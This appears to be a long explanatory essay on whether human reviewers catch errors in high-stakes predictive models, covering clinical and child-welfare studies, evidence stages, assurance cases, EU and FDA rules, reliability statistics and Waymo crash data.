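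Some readers of medical images do resist an AI's advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers saw brain scans on which the AI had marked harmless features as aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as normal without the AI's marks and 23% with them, while very experienced readers rated 63% as normal either way. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, found that 12 British specialists almost never said they would change their minds about an X-ray after seeing the AI's answer. The specialists had recorded their own diagnosis first, which may have protected them from bad advice. But the researchers used the specialists' majority opinion as the correct answer, so the study cannot show whether they also rejected good advice.

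Distrusting a recommendation does not always stop people from following it. Participants in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study of mostly nurses, trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. Trainee radiologists in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) often classified a breast image correctly when the AI's risk estimate was wrong. In 19.4% of those cases, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to fit the estimate, which an audit of their readings alone would have missed.

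The evidence that training or explanations protect people from a model's errors is weak. Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did little to protect clinicians from a biased model. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, all 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI, but those who received advice with planted errors still reasoned less accurately than the rest. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it can't show whether the course helped. Warnings may help more than either. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports three experiments with an invented medical task, which suggest that warnings make people less likely to adopt an AI system's bias.

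### Do people lose the skill they need to check?

A reviewer who stops practising may become worse at spotting errors. Many younger doctors worry about this, and a study from Poland seemed to confirm it. Four endoscopy centres introduced AI for colonoscopies in late 2021, then used it on some days but not others. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after that introduction. According to Zhou, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

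The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Zhou notes that the paper does not make clear how patients came to be examined without AI after its introduction. The paper also does not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone. However, the later group had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so this difference between the groups should have raised the detection rate slightly.

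Any drop in detection seems to have been in less dangerous growths. The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), and doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight after.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no loss of skill among 13 doctors after AI was removed. The trial followed them through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI, and measured the share of patients in whom they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

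| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their rate was higher after AI was removed than before it was introduced, mostly because the three doctors with the lowest initial rates did a smaller share of the colonoscopies (56 of 476, down from 299 of 678). The rise almost disappeared when the researchers accounted for differences between doctors. For experienced doctors, the result does not fit well with a loss as large as the Polish one, but a smaller loss is possible.

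Both studies may be right. The Norwegian measure excludes polyps under 5 millimetres, and the Polish doctors may have been missing mainly small ones. The Polish doctors also kept using AI on other days, so they may have got used to waiting for its prompts, while the Norwegians knew it was no longer available. For now, loss of skill is a reason to keep testing people without the model, but the evidence is too weak to justify rejecting a model that finds more disease.

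### What do child-welfare screeners add?

Child-protection hotlines provide evidence from real decisions. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners hear reports of suspected abuse or neglect and decide with their supervisors which ones to investigate. Since 2016 the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, calculated from county records such as earlier reports and time in jail. The score reflects the estimated probability that the county will remove the child from home within two years. For the highest scores, the county investigates unless a supervisor overrides the tool.

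Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed the staff. The screeners had heard the allegation, which the score did not take into account. They could also consider the caller's motives, such as a custody dispute. They wanted to know whether the child was safe now, while the model predicted a removal that might be two years away. A screener could therefore reject a score without thinking the prediction was wrong. But screeners knew little about how the tool worked, and they felt pressure from the organisation over how they used it.

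For a time, a software fault made the tool miscalculate some of its inputs and display wrong scores, which let researchers check whether screeners could recognise them. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with the correct ones and found that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when rejecting it required a supervisor's approval. This result is much more encouraging than those of the experiments with online volunteers, probably because the screeners could compare the score with the call and the family's records.

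Their decisions also reduced a racial gap. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) analysed four years of decisions in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. Based on the score alone, the share of reports investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for White children. With staff making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. It is less clear whether their decisions were also more accurate. Researchers can check how well staff predicted later removals, but that is the label the model was trained to predict, and it is a proxy for the danger staff were trying to assess.

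A randomised trial can avoid this problem by measuring what happens to the children. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports one from another part of the United States. Child-protection workers had access to a risk score for some reports but not others, and fewer children were later hospitalised for injuries when workers had the score. The trial supports giving workers a score, but it did not test basing decisions on the score alone.

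### Do human-oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green, who ran the bail and loan experiments with Chen, later reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask, and that the policies make it easier for agencies to adopt flawed tools. An agency can answer any complaint about a tool by saying that a person makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

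Professional bodies accept part of this argument. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), a statement by five radiology societies, says that automation bias can impair readers' ability to exercise oversight. The law can make the reviewer's position worse. Sánchez explains that a doctor may be liable for the misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, but may also be liable for ignoring a correct one. The doctor therefore has a reason to choose whichever course is easier to defend, even if the other would be better for the patient.

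Defenders of oversight reply that most of the failures come from badly designed roles. Vaccaro and colleagues do not conclude that combining people and AI is a bad idea. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, the AI gave its answer and a person then made the final choice. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. In those, the combination did better than the better of the two alone, though the numbers were too small to rule out chance. The MASAI trial is stronger evidence because it tested a planned division of work between radiologists and AI.

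Green would probably accept MASAI as a good example. He wants agencies to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval, before they adopt an algorithm. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what to do when nobody has tested the reviewers. Green has the better case here, because an agency that defends a tool by pointing to the person who checks it should have to show that the checking works. But an untested reviewer can still be useful, as the Allegheny screeners showed when the software failed.

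### When does a reviewer add safety?

A reviewer is most likely to help when they have evidence that the model did not use, as a screener does after hearing a call. They should record their own judgement before they see the model's, at least for cases where an error would be serious. Doing so improved accuracy and reduced the racial gap in Green and Chen's experiment. It also takes longer, so an agency that introduces a model mainly to save staff time may leave reviewers too little time to do it.

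The person must also be able to overrule the model in practice. If a screener needs a supervisor's signature to reject a score but not to accept it, some wrong scores will stand because the screener is busy. Managers who treat frequent disagreement as a fault will see less disagreement, whether or not the model has improved. Where outcomes make it possible, they should check which overrides were right.

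A reviewer can also add safety more easily by checking for only one kind of error. Suppose 1% of the patients a model clears are ill, and missing one is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary test. If a doctor reviews only the cleared patients, the review does more good than harm if the doctor is at least about five times as likely to recall an ill patient as a healthy one. If both errors were equally bad, the doctor would have to be 99 times as likely. This calculation leaves out the doctor's time, which could be substantial because 99 of every 100 cleared patients are healthy.

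An organisation can test whether its reviewers meet such a standard by mixing known errors with correct outputs at a realistic rate and counting how many of each the reviewers overrule. The test should include cases where the model fails to flag a problem, and it should record the final action as well as the reading. The organisation should repeat the test after reviewers have used the model for some months, because they may have come to trust it more or lost some of their skill. Until it has results, it should judge the model's safety as if nobody were checking the outputs.

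## What must be shown before a model may be used?

An organisation that cannot rely on its reviewers needs good evidence about the model itself before the model affects anyone. Builders usually offer an accuracy figure, but that figure is of little use if the model predicts the wrong thing or if no prediction would help with the decision.

### Is prediction the right tool?

*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) sets three minimum criteria for using a model in a high-stakes decision. Validity means the model predicts what its builders think it predicts, accurately enough in the setting where people use it. Value alignment means the model is compatible with the values of the people it affects and the staff who work with it, such as fairness and privacy. Reliability means its output stays consistent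 over time, between users and under changed conditions. Validity comes first, because nobody can judge whether a score is fair to families without knowing what it measures.

To test validity, Coston and colleagues suggest imagining an oracle that could answer any question about the future. The staff of a child-protection hotline might ask it whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year if nobody investigates. The county's records don't contain that outcome. They show whether someone reported the child again, but people sometimes report safe children and miss children in danger. They also report poor families and families of colour more often at the same level of risk. The records show removals from home too, but only for families the county has investigated. An investigation can also bring a family help that prevents harm, which makes the family look safe in the records, just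 as intensive care made pneumonia patients with asthma look low-risk.

There can still be some reason to trust a proxy. Coston and colleagues cite a study of the Allegheny tool, which was trained on removals. The study found that children with higher scores were also at higher risk of hospital treatment for injuries. This supports using removals as the label, though it doesn't show that using the score improves decisions.

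The population and the inputs need the same scrutiny. If a state starts requiring sports coaches to report suspected abuse, its hotline will receive calls that nobody would have made when the training data were collected. An input with no plausible connection to the outcome, such as face shape in a model that predicts criminality, should rule a model out. Coston and colleagues concede that a perfect match is impossible, since training data always come from the past. Their questions help people find mismatches but don't specify how much mismatch is acceptable.

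Even a valid prediction may not be enough to decide what to do. Jon Kleinberg, who led the bail study, and other colleagues had argued that many policy problems resemble deciding whether to carry an umbrella, where a forecast of rain is enough because the umbrella won't change the weather. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, reply that they have not found any real policy problem of this kind. A court may know that a defendant has a 40% chance of missing a hearing without knowing whether a reminder would cut that chance to 20%. If a reminder would, jail may be unnecessary. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) likewise argues for designing and evaluating the whole intervention rather than the prediction alone.

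### Who has to prove it?

Wang and colleagues go further and argue that developers should have to justify any use of predictive optimization, their term for using machine learning to predict a person's future and basing a decision about that person on the prediction. A college does this if it admits applicants according to a model's forecast of their first-year grades, but not if it admits everyone above a fixed test score.

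Wang and colleagues found 47 possible examples in 387 reports, articles and web pages, and examined eight consequential ones, including COMPAS, the Allegheny tool and the health model that predicted costs. They raise seven objections. Good predictions may lead to bad decisions, labels may be poor proxies, populations may shift, life outcomes may be hard to predict, and accuracy may differ between groups. The people being scored may also be unable to contest a decision, or may change their behaviour to get a better score.

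Contesting a decision takes an explanation, access to one's own data and someone to hear the appeal. Providing these uses staff time that the model was supposed to save. Without such safeguards, a welfare-fraud algorithm in the Netherlands wrongly accused 30,000 parents, often because of incorrect data, and the government eventually resigned. Models can also change how people behave. American transplant officials considered giving kidneys to the patients who a model predicted would live longest after a transplant. They rejected the plan partly because patients whose kidneys failed younger would have had a better chance of a transplant, which would have given people with kidney disease less reason to look after their kidneys.

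Because the same flaws recur, Wang and colleagues call such systems "presumptively illegitimate" in their 2023 draft until the developer has answered each objection. In the 2024 journal version, they say instead that the flaws cause predictive optimization to fail on its own terms. In both versions, they want to end the need for critics to prove harm repeatedly, usually without the data or the code.

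Wang and colleagues rate the evidence as partial or circumstantial in 34 of the 56 combinations of system and objection. They attribute this to secretive companies and a lack of research, which is plausible, but a missing study can't count as a failure. The evidence is a better reason to ask every developer these questions than to expect every developer to fail. Wang and colleagues also vary how much must be proved. An advertiser predicting who wants a holiday has little to prove, while more is required of governments and for decisions that have severe consequences, that people can't avoid by going elsewhere, or that impose a burden such as jail.

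One reply is that the existing human process should bear the same burden, because otherwise a bad process can stay in use just because it was there first. Wang and colleagues themselves describe human judgement as noisy, costly and biased, and say that officials rarely test the rules they write. The Oregon admissions committee would have failed any test that the simple formula had to pass.

It is still reasonable to ask the developer for the evidence, because the developer has the data, profits from the sale, and can spread one fault to every customer. But the standard should be comparative. An agency should publish the error rates of its current process, because without them nobody can tell whether a model would be an improvement. Wang and colleagues come close to accepting a comparative standard when they say that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting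 it down, would do serious harm. The alternatives they suggest include simple published rules and lotteries among qualified applicants. A lottery might suit research grants, but they concede that it may not suit bail.

### Five stages of evidence

Once prediction seems worthwhile, builders can test a model in stages, each of which can expose faults that the one before it missed.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
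|---|---|---|
| Held-out test: score the model on cases set aside | Overfitting, and average error on similar cases | Leaks, poor labels, performance elsewhere |
| External validation: use data from other places or times | Shortcuts and distribution shift | Whether live data arrive complete and in time |
| Silent trial: run on live cases, with output hidden | Missing or late data, number of alarms | How staff will respond |
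| Randomised trial: let chance decide who gets the model | Whether decisions and outcomes improve | Rare harms, other settings, later versions |
| Surveillance: keep measuring after release | Decline, rare harms, unexpected uses | What caused a change |

A model's score on held-out data estimates its average error on similar cases. Any further conclusion, such as that the model will save lives, requires additional assumptions. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) recommend that researchers state those assumptions, look for evidence for and against them, and limit the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

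InSight, a sepsis alarm from the Californian company Dascena, went through most of these stages. It relied mainly on vital signs such as heart rate and temperature. Desautels and colleagues (2016) tested it on intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. They reported an AUC of 88% at the onset of sepsis, when a warning is least useful, compared with 61% for a standard checklist. Mao and colleagues (2018) then tested it on records from an institution in San Francisco and several others. On the San Francisco records, the AUC was 92% for sepsis at onset and 85% for severe sepsis four hours before onset.

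External validation has to be repeated where the predicted outcome is much more or less common than in the data used to build the model. The Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for defendants awaiting trial, drew on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. Wang and colleagues report that in some places using it, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in those data, so its thresholds kept too many people in jail.

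It also matters who validates a model. Dascena employees co-wrote both InSight studies. In January 2020 a team led by Google researchers reported that their model for reading mammograms made fewer errors than the original readers in Britain and the United States, and outperformed six radiologists. They called it ready for clinical trials. John Quackenbush, a biostatistician at Harvard, objected that nobody independent had confirmed the results, and that the paper gave too little detail for anyone to try. In Harvard Public Health's *Artificial Intelligence's Promise and Peril*, he recalls Anil Potti at Duke University, whose genetic predictions of how cancer patients would respond to chemotherapy were used in trials even though other researchers couldn't reproduce them. Potti had falsified data, and patients were harmed. Quackenbush did not suspect Google of anything similar, and the team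 later published more detail.

InSight has no published silent trial, but a Canadian model shows how useful one can be. *The silent trial* (Kwong et al., 2022) describes a network that reads ultrasound scans of infants to predict whether a swollen kidney is obstructed. Its AUC was 90% in development. On live cases, with its output hidden from doctors so that it could not affect treatment, the AUC was 50%, no better than guessing. The live cases differed from the development data in the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format. After corrections, the AUC was 85% to 91% in two further silent trials.

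InSight's randomised trial ran in two intensive-care units in San Francisco, before Mao and colleagues had published their validation. Shimabukuro and colleagues (2017) assigned 142 patients either to the hospital's existing sepsis alarm or to that alarm plus InSight. Sixteen of the 75 patients without InSight died, compared with 6 of the 67 with it, a difference of 12.4 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is

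$$\sqrt{\frac{0.213\times 0.787}{75}+\frac{0.090\times 0.910}{67}}\approx 5.9 \text{ points}$$

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 24 points. One more death in the InSight group would have stretched it to include zero. The result was a good reason to run a larger trial, as MASAI later did for mammography, but a poor basis for equipping every hospital.

Burdick and colleagues (2020) reported that after nine hospitals introduced InSight, a sepsis alarm, deaths in hospital among patients with at least two warning signs of sepsis fell by 39.5%. But the study had no comparison group, and hospitals often retrain their staff when they install an alarm, so the retraining may explain some of the fall.

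Some before-and-after comparisons are weaker still because they count only patients with a recorded diagnosis. Suppose a hospital records 100 sepsis cases a year and 20 of those patients die. A new alarm then leads it to record 50 milder cases that it used to miss, one of which is fatal. The death rate falls from 20% to 14% even though the alarm has saved no one. Burdick and colleagues made this error less likely by using warning signs to decide which patients to count.

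A model's accuracy can also mislead after release. *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* discusses how a prediction of high unemployment risk can fulfil itself. If an agency gives less help to job seekers who a model predicts will stay unemployed, more of them will stay unemployed, and the model will look accurate. The agency therefore has to track what happens to people as well as whether the predictions come true.

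### The assurance case

Someone still has to decide whether this evidence is enough to permit the model's use. Engineers in aviation, railways and nuclear power often organise such evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The main claim is supported by sub-claims, each of which is supported by further claims or directly by evidence.

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York adapted the idea to learned components in a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems). Its six stages cover the component's role in the wider system, its safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, builders produce evidence and the part of the argument it supports.

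Take a camera-based pedestrian detector for an imaginary campus shuttle bus that travels at 18 km/h, or 5 metres per second. If the system takes one second to react and the brakes slow the bus by 2.5 metres per second every second, the bus needs

$$5\times 1+\frac{5^2}{2\times 2.5}=10 \text{ metres}$$

to stop. The engineers add a margin and require detection at 15 metres. The top claim is that the detector is safe enough for this bus, on this campus, in daylight.

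| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Detection at 15 metres leaves room to stop | Braking calculation and track tests |
| The data cover everyone the bus may meet | Counts of children, wheelchair users, people pushing bicycles and people crossing away from crossings |
| The training method suits the task | Record of the alternatives tried and the reasons for the choice |
| The detector meets its required detection rate | Results on images that a separate team kept from the builders |
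| It works in the bus as it did in testing | Live trials, and a safe stop when the camera fails |

Writing down the data claim might have helped Uber, whose software did not allow for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. A reviewer could have asked to see the table's row for such pedestrians. The argument also lets reviewers see which claims a change would undermine. If the operator raises the speed to 36 km/h, the stopping distance becomes 30 metres and the top claim no longer holds, even though the detector is as accurate as before.

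An assurance case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and broke up over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its makers had recently finished a safety case for it. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that they had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and that the people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Whoever approves a case should therefore give it to someone with the time and independence to look for hazards it missed.

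### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act will make something like this compulsory, but the main duties had not begun to apply by December 2026. The Act treats a system as high-risk if it can seriously threaten health, safety or fundamental rights, as in credit scoring, recruitment, the courts or robot-assisted surgery. According to the European Commission, providers of such systems will have to assess and reduce risks, use high-quality data, log activity, document the system, inform the organisations that use it, arrange human oversight, and make the system highly accurate, robust and secure. The Act also bans some uses outright, including, since February 2025, predicting from profiling alone that a person will commit a crime.

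Most of the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, such as medical devices, that already have their own safety laws.

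The amended Act largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. Once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling units of the same type and model. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. But a credit-scoring model for private buyers such as banks, first sold in November 2027, could escape the duties indefinitely. This gives companies a reason to sell early and then avoid major improvements.

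The Act is stricter about procedure than about results. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers must test a system before release, against measures and thresholds fixed in advance. This stops a developer from choosing a measure that makes the system look good after seeing the scores. Testing in real-world conditions is optional. According to its *Article 15* page, a system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. Neither article sets a minimum figure or requires proof that the people affected fare better.

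Updates can trigger a new assessment. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, a system counts as new if its purpose changes or if a change may affect its compliance. When a system keeps learning after release, the resulting changes don't make it new if the provider planned them and had them assessed at the start.

Medical devices will have to satisfy both the Act and the Union's device regulations, which require a clinical evaluation. The industry body MedTech Europe wanted a single route and may still get one. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) notes that the Commission has proposed making the device rules the main framework. A progress report by the Council of the European Union (2026) says the Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027.

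### What American law requires of medical devices

The United States has no equivalent law covering all high-stakes models, but the FDA regulates many of the medical ones. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. For software that reads scans, the evidence is often a comparison of its output with experts' readings of stored images. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises clinicians. Among other conditions, clinicians must be able to review the basis of its recommendations themselves. Epic's sepsis model spread to hundreds of hospitals without FDA clearance.

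A manufacturer that significantly changes a cleared device normally needs a new clearance. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Under FDA guidance, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example, a company might plan to retrain its network on images from a new scanner and release the new version only if sensitivity on a fixed set of cases stays above 90%. It could then update the device without a new submission to the FDA, though a change outside the plan could still require one. Such plans let companies repair a model quickly when patients or equipment change, but they don't usually include a test of whether doctors respond to the new version as they did to the old one.

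FDA clearance of AI-enabled medical devices seldom rests on patient outcomes. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin and colleagues (2025) examined the public summaries for 691 devices cleared by mid-2023 and found that fewer than 1% reported patient outcomes. IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018, detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the images. Its makers ran one of the most careful early studies, but they measured only accuracy, not whether patients kept more of their sight. They tested the device on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care sites, against targets fixed in advance. It achieved a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91%, above its targets of 85% and 82.5%.

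For IDx-DR, accuracy was reasonable evidence of benefit, because doctors already knew that treating diabetic retinopathy early protects sight. The remaining doubt was whether patients who tested positive would go to a specialist. Accuracy is weaker evidence for a sepsis alarm, because the alarm's benefit depends on whether a nurse responds, whether the doctor had already noticed the sepsis, and whether earlier antibiotics help that patient. A hospital considering such an alarm should ask for a randomised trial even if the FDA has cleared it.

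## How much testing shows that a model fails rarely enough?

IDx-DR's makers tested it on 900 people, which was enough to estimate how often it misses diabetic eye disease. But 900 people were far too few to rule out a rare and dangerous fault, because a fault that never appeared in the tests could still affect one patient in 300.

### The rule of three

That figure comes from a short calculation. Suppose a model fails with probability $p$ on each trial, independently of the others. The probability of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time satisfies

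$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a model completes $n$ trials without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about $3/n$, because at any higher rate at least one failure would have been very likely. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million trials therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, and the same claim takes about 4.7 million trials in total, with no other failures.

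Aircraft makers face a much harder target, usually less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for each critical system. A test of three billion hours without a failure would take one unit about 340,000 years, or a thousand units 340 years. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) defends the target as reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

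### Why testing alone cannot reach one in a billion

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA's Butler and Finelli (1993) looked for ways around this arithmetic. They considered a program that should fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, a tester would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

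Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to examine whether engineers could save time by fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. One program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

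Faster testing helps programs that receive inputs infrequently. A flight-control program receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it can't go much faster than flying. A program that receives one input a day could in theory meet the same target after 1.3 years of testing at ten inputs a second. Many learned models in hospitals and courts also receive inputs infrequently, but testing them is limited by a shortage of labels. Somebody has to know the right answer to each test case, and few hospitals have three million patients with reliable diagnoses.

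Another idea is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the output that most versions agree on. If three versions each fail once in 10,000 hours, independently, two will fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for every team. Networks trained on the same scans would probably also tend to fail on the same inputs.

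### What prior evidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini asked what a clean test should lead someone to believe about the future. For an observer who starts with almost no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that a system with $t_0$ clean hours will run for another $t$ hours without failing is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 clean hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000. A 95% chance covers only the next 53.

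An observer who already has good reason to trust the system can conclude more, but most of that confidence comes from the earlier reason. Suppose engineers want to be 50% sure that a system will run for a million hours without failing, and they have time to test it for 1,000. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a test with no failures is enough only if the engineers had put the probability at 46% beforehand, so the test adds four percentage points.

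Some of that prior confidence could come from the builders' record. If ten earlier systems built by the same method all met the standard, and nothing else is known, the probability that the next one will is still only 11/12, or 92%. Few builders can show that their earlier systems met such a standard. Simple designs, small changes to trusted products and mathematical proofs also add confidence. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that all this evidence together would not usually close a gap of several orders of magnitude between the reliability that testing can show and the reliability required.

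They didn't claim that such reliable software cannot exist. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But only long use can establish a record like that. Aviation's software guidelines dealt with this by setting no numerical limit on software errors. British nuclear guidelines told engineers never to assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needs a lower failure rate must have a separate backup. The nuclear approach seems more honest, because it keeps the rest of the plant's design from depending on reliability that nobody has shown.

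In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) explain that the lowest failure rate anyone can show depends on the system and the evidence. It is much lower for a few lines of code than for an air traffic control network. Readers sometimes cite the 1993 paper as proof that nobody can ever show a failure rate below one in 10,000 or 100,000, a reading that Littlewood and Strigini reject.

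### How many miles without a death?

In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they match or beat that rate. The rule of three gives the first answer, which is about 275 million miles without a death, or $3/(1.09\times10^{-8})$.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
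|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Better than human drivers, if the true rate is 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

The second row gives the distance needed for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars' safety by test driving before selling them.

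Waymo has since driven much of that distance with paying passengers. Waymo (2026) analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and reported 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, a reduction of 95%. These figures imply the approximate totals in the first two rows below. The last row uses the national death rate.

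| Outcome over 271 million miles | Human drivers, expected | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any injury | 1,025 | 185 |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |
| Deaths | 3 | At least 1 |

Chance cannot explain a gap of 840 injury crashes, but it could explain a low number of deaths. The distance is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure assumes no deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him. The Waymo car may not have been at fault, but the analysis counts crashes either way. Even if this was the only death, a fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have at most one death over this distance about 20% of the time.

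The national rate is also a rough standard. It includes freeways and country roads, and it divides deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles, while a fatal crash with another car would count fully against Waymo's miles alone. Waymo has published a separate human benchmark for fatal crashes but doesn't yet report its own results against it, because it has driven too few miles.

There are good reasons to expect fewer deaths. Waymo's software doesn't speed or drive drunk. When Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, its software avoided all of them in the role of the driver who started the crash, and 82% in the role of the other driver. If deaths have fallen as much as serious injuries, Waymo is already saving lives. But a learned driver might have fewer of the crashes typical of human drivers and still have a rare fatal fault of its own, such as the one that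 made Uber's software keep discarding its record of Elaine Herzberg's movement.

A large improvement would take much less driving to confirm than a 20% one. Suppose Waymo's death rate is a fifth of the human rate. In 580 million miles, human drivers would average about 6.3 deaths. The chance of two or fewer deaths would be 5% for human drivers and 87% for Waymo. Waymo added about 50 million miles in the spring of 2026, and at that pace it would reach 580 million around the end of 2027.

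### Which human drivers?

The 82% also depends on the human drivers in the comparison. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed analysis of 56.7 million miles, sets out Waymo's method. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers using police crash reports and mileage records for the same types of vehicle and road in the same places. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for the time of day because the mileage records are annual averages.

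Police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises its estimate of human drivers' injury crash rate to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about three-quarters.

Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human drivers in the comparison include distracted people and people in old cars. They think the result mostly shows the effect of automatic emergency braking, which any new car can have. Waymo's data to March 2026 don't fit that explanation well. This braking mainly prevents a car from hitting the one ahead, but Waymo had only 48% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in front-to-rear collisions and 96% fewer at intersections. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, also compared Waymo's cars with recent car models over 25 million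 miles and found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo. The critics are right that alert, sober drivers would be a harder standard, but nobody records how many miles such people drive.

Another objection is that an empty car has nobody inside to injure. Hatlestad (2026), in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, points out that Waymo's cars had no passenger for nearly half of their 121 million miles in California over 18 months. This probably makes the injury figure look a little better than it should. But it can't explain most of the reduction, because crashes in which an airbag inflated also fell, by 82%, and airbags inflate whether or not there is a passenger.

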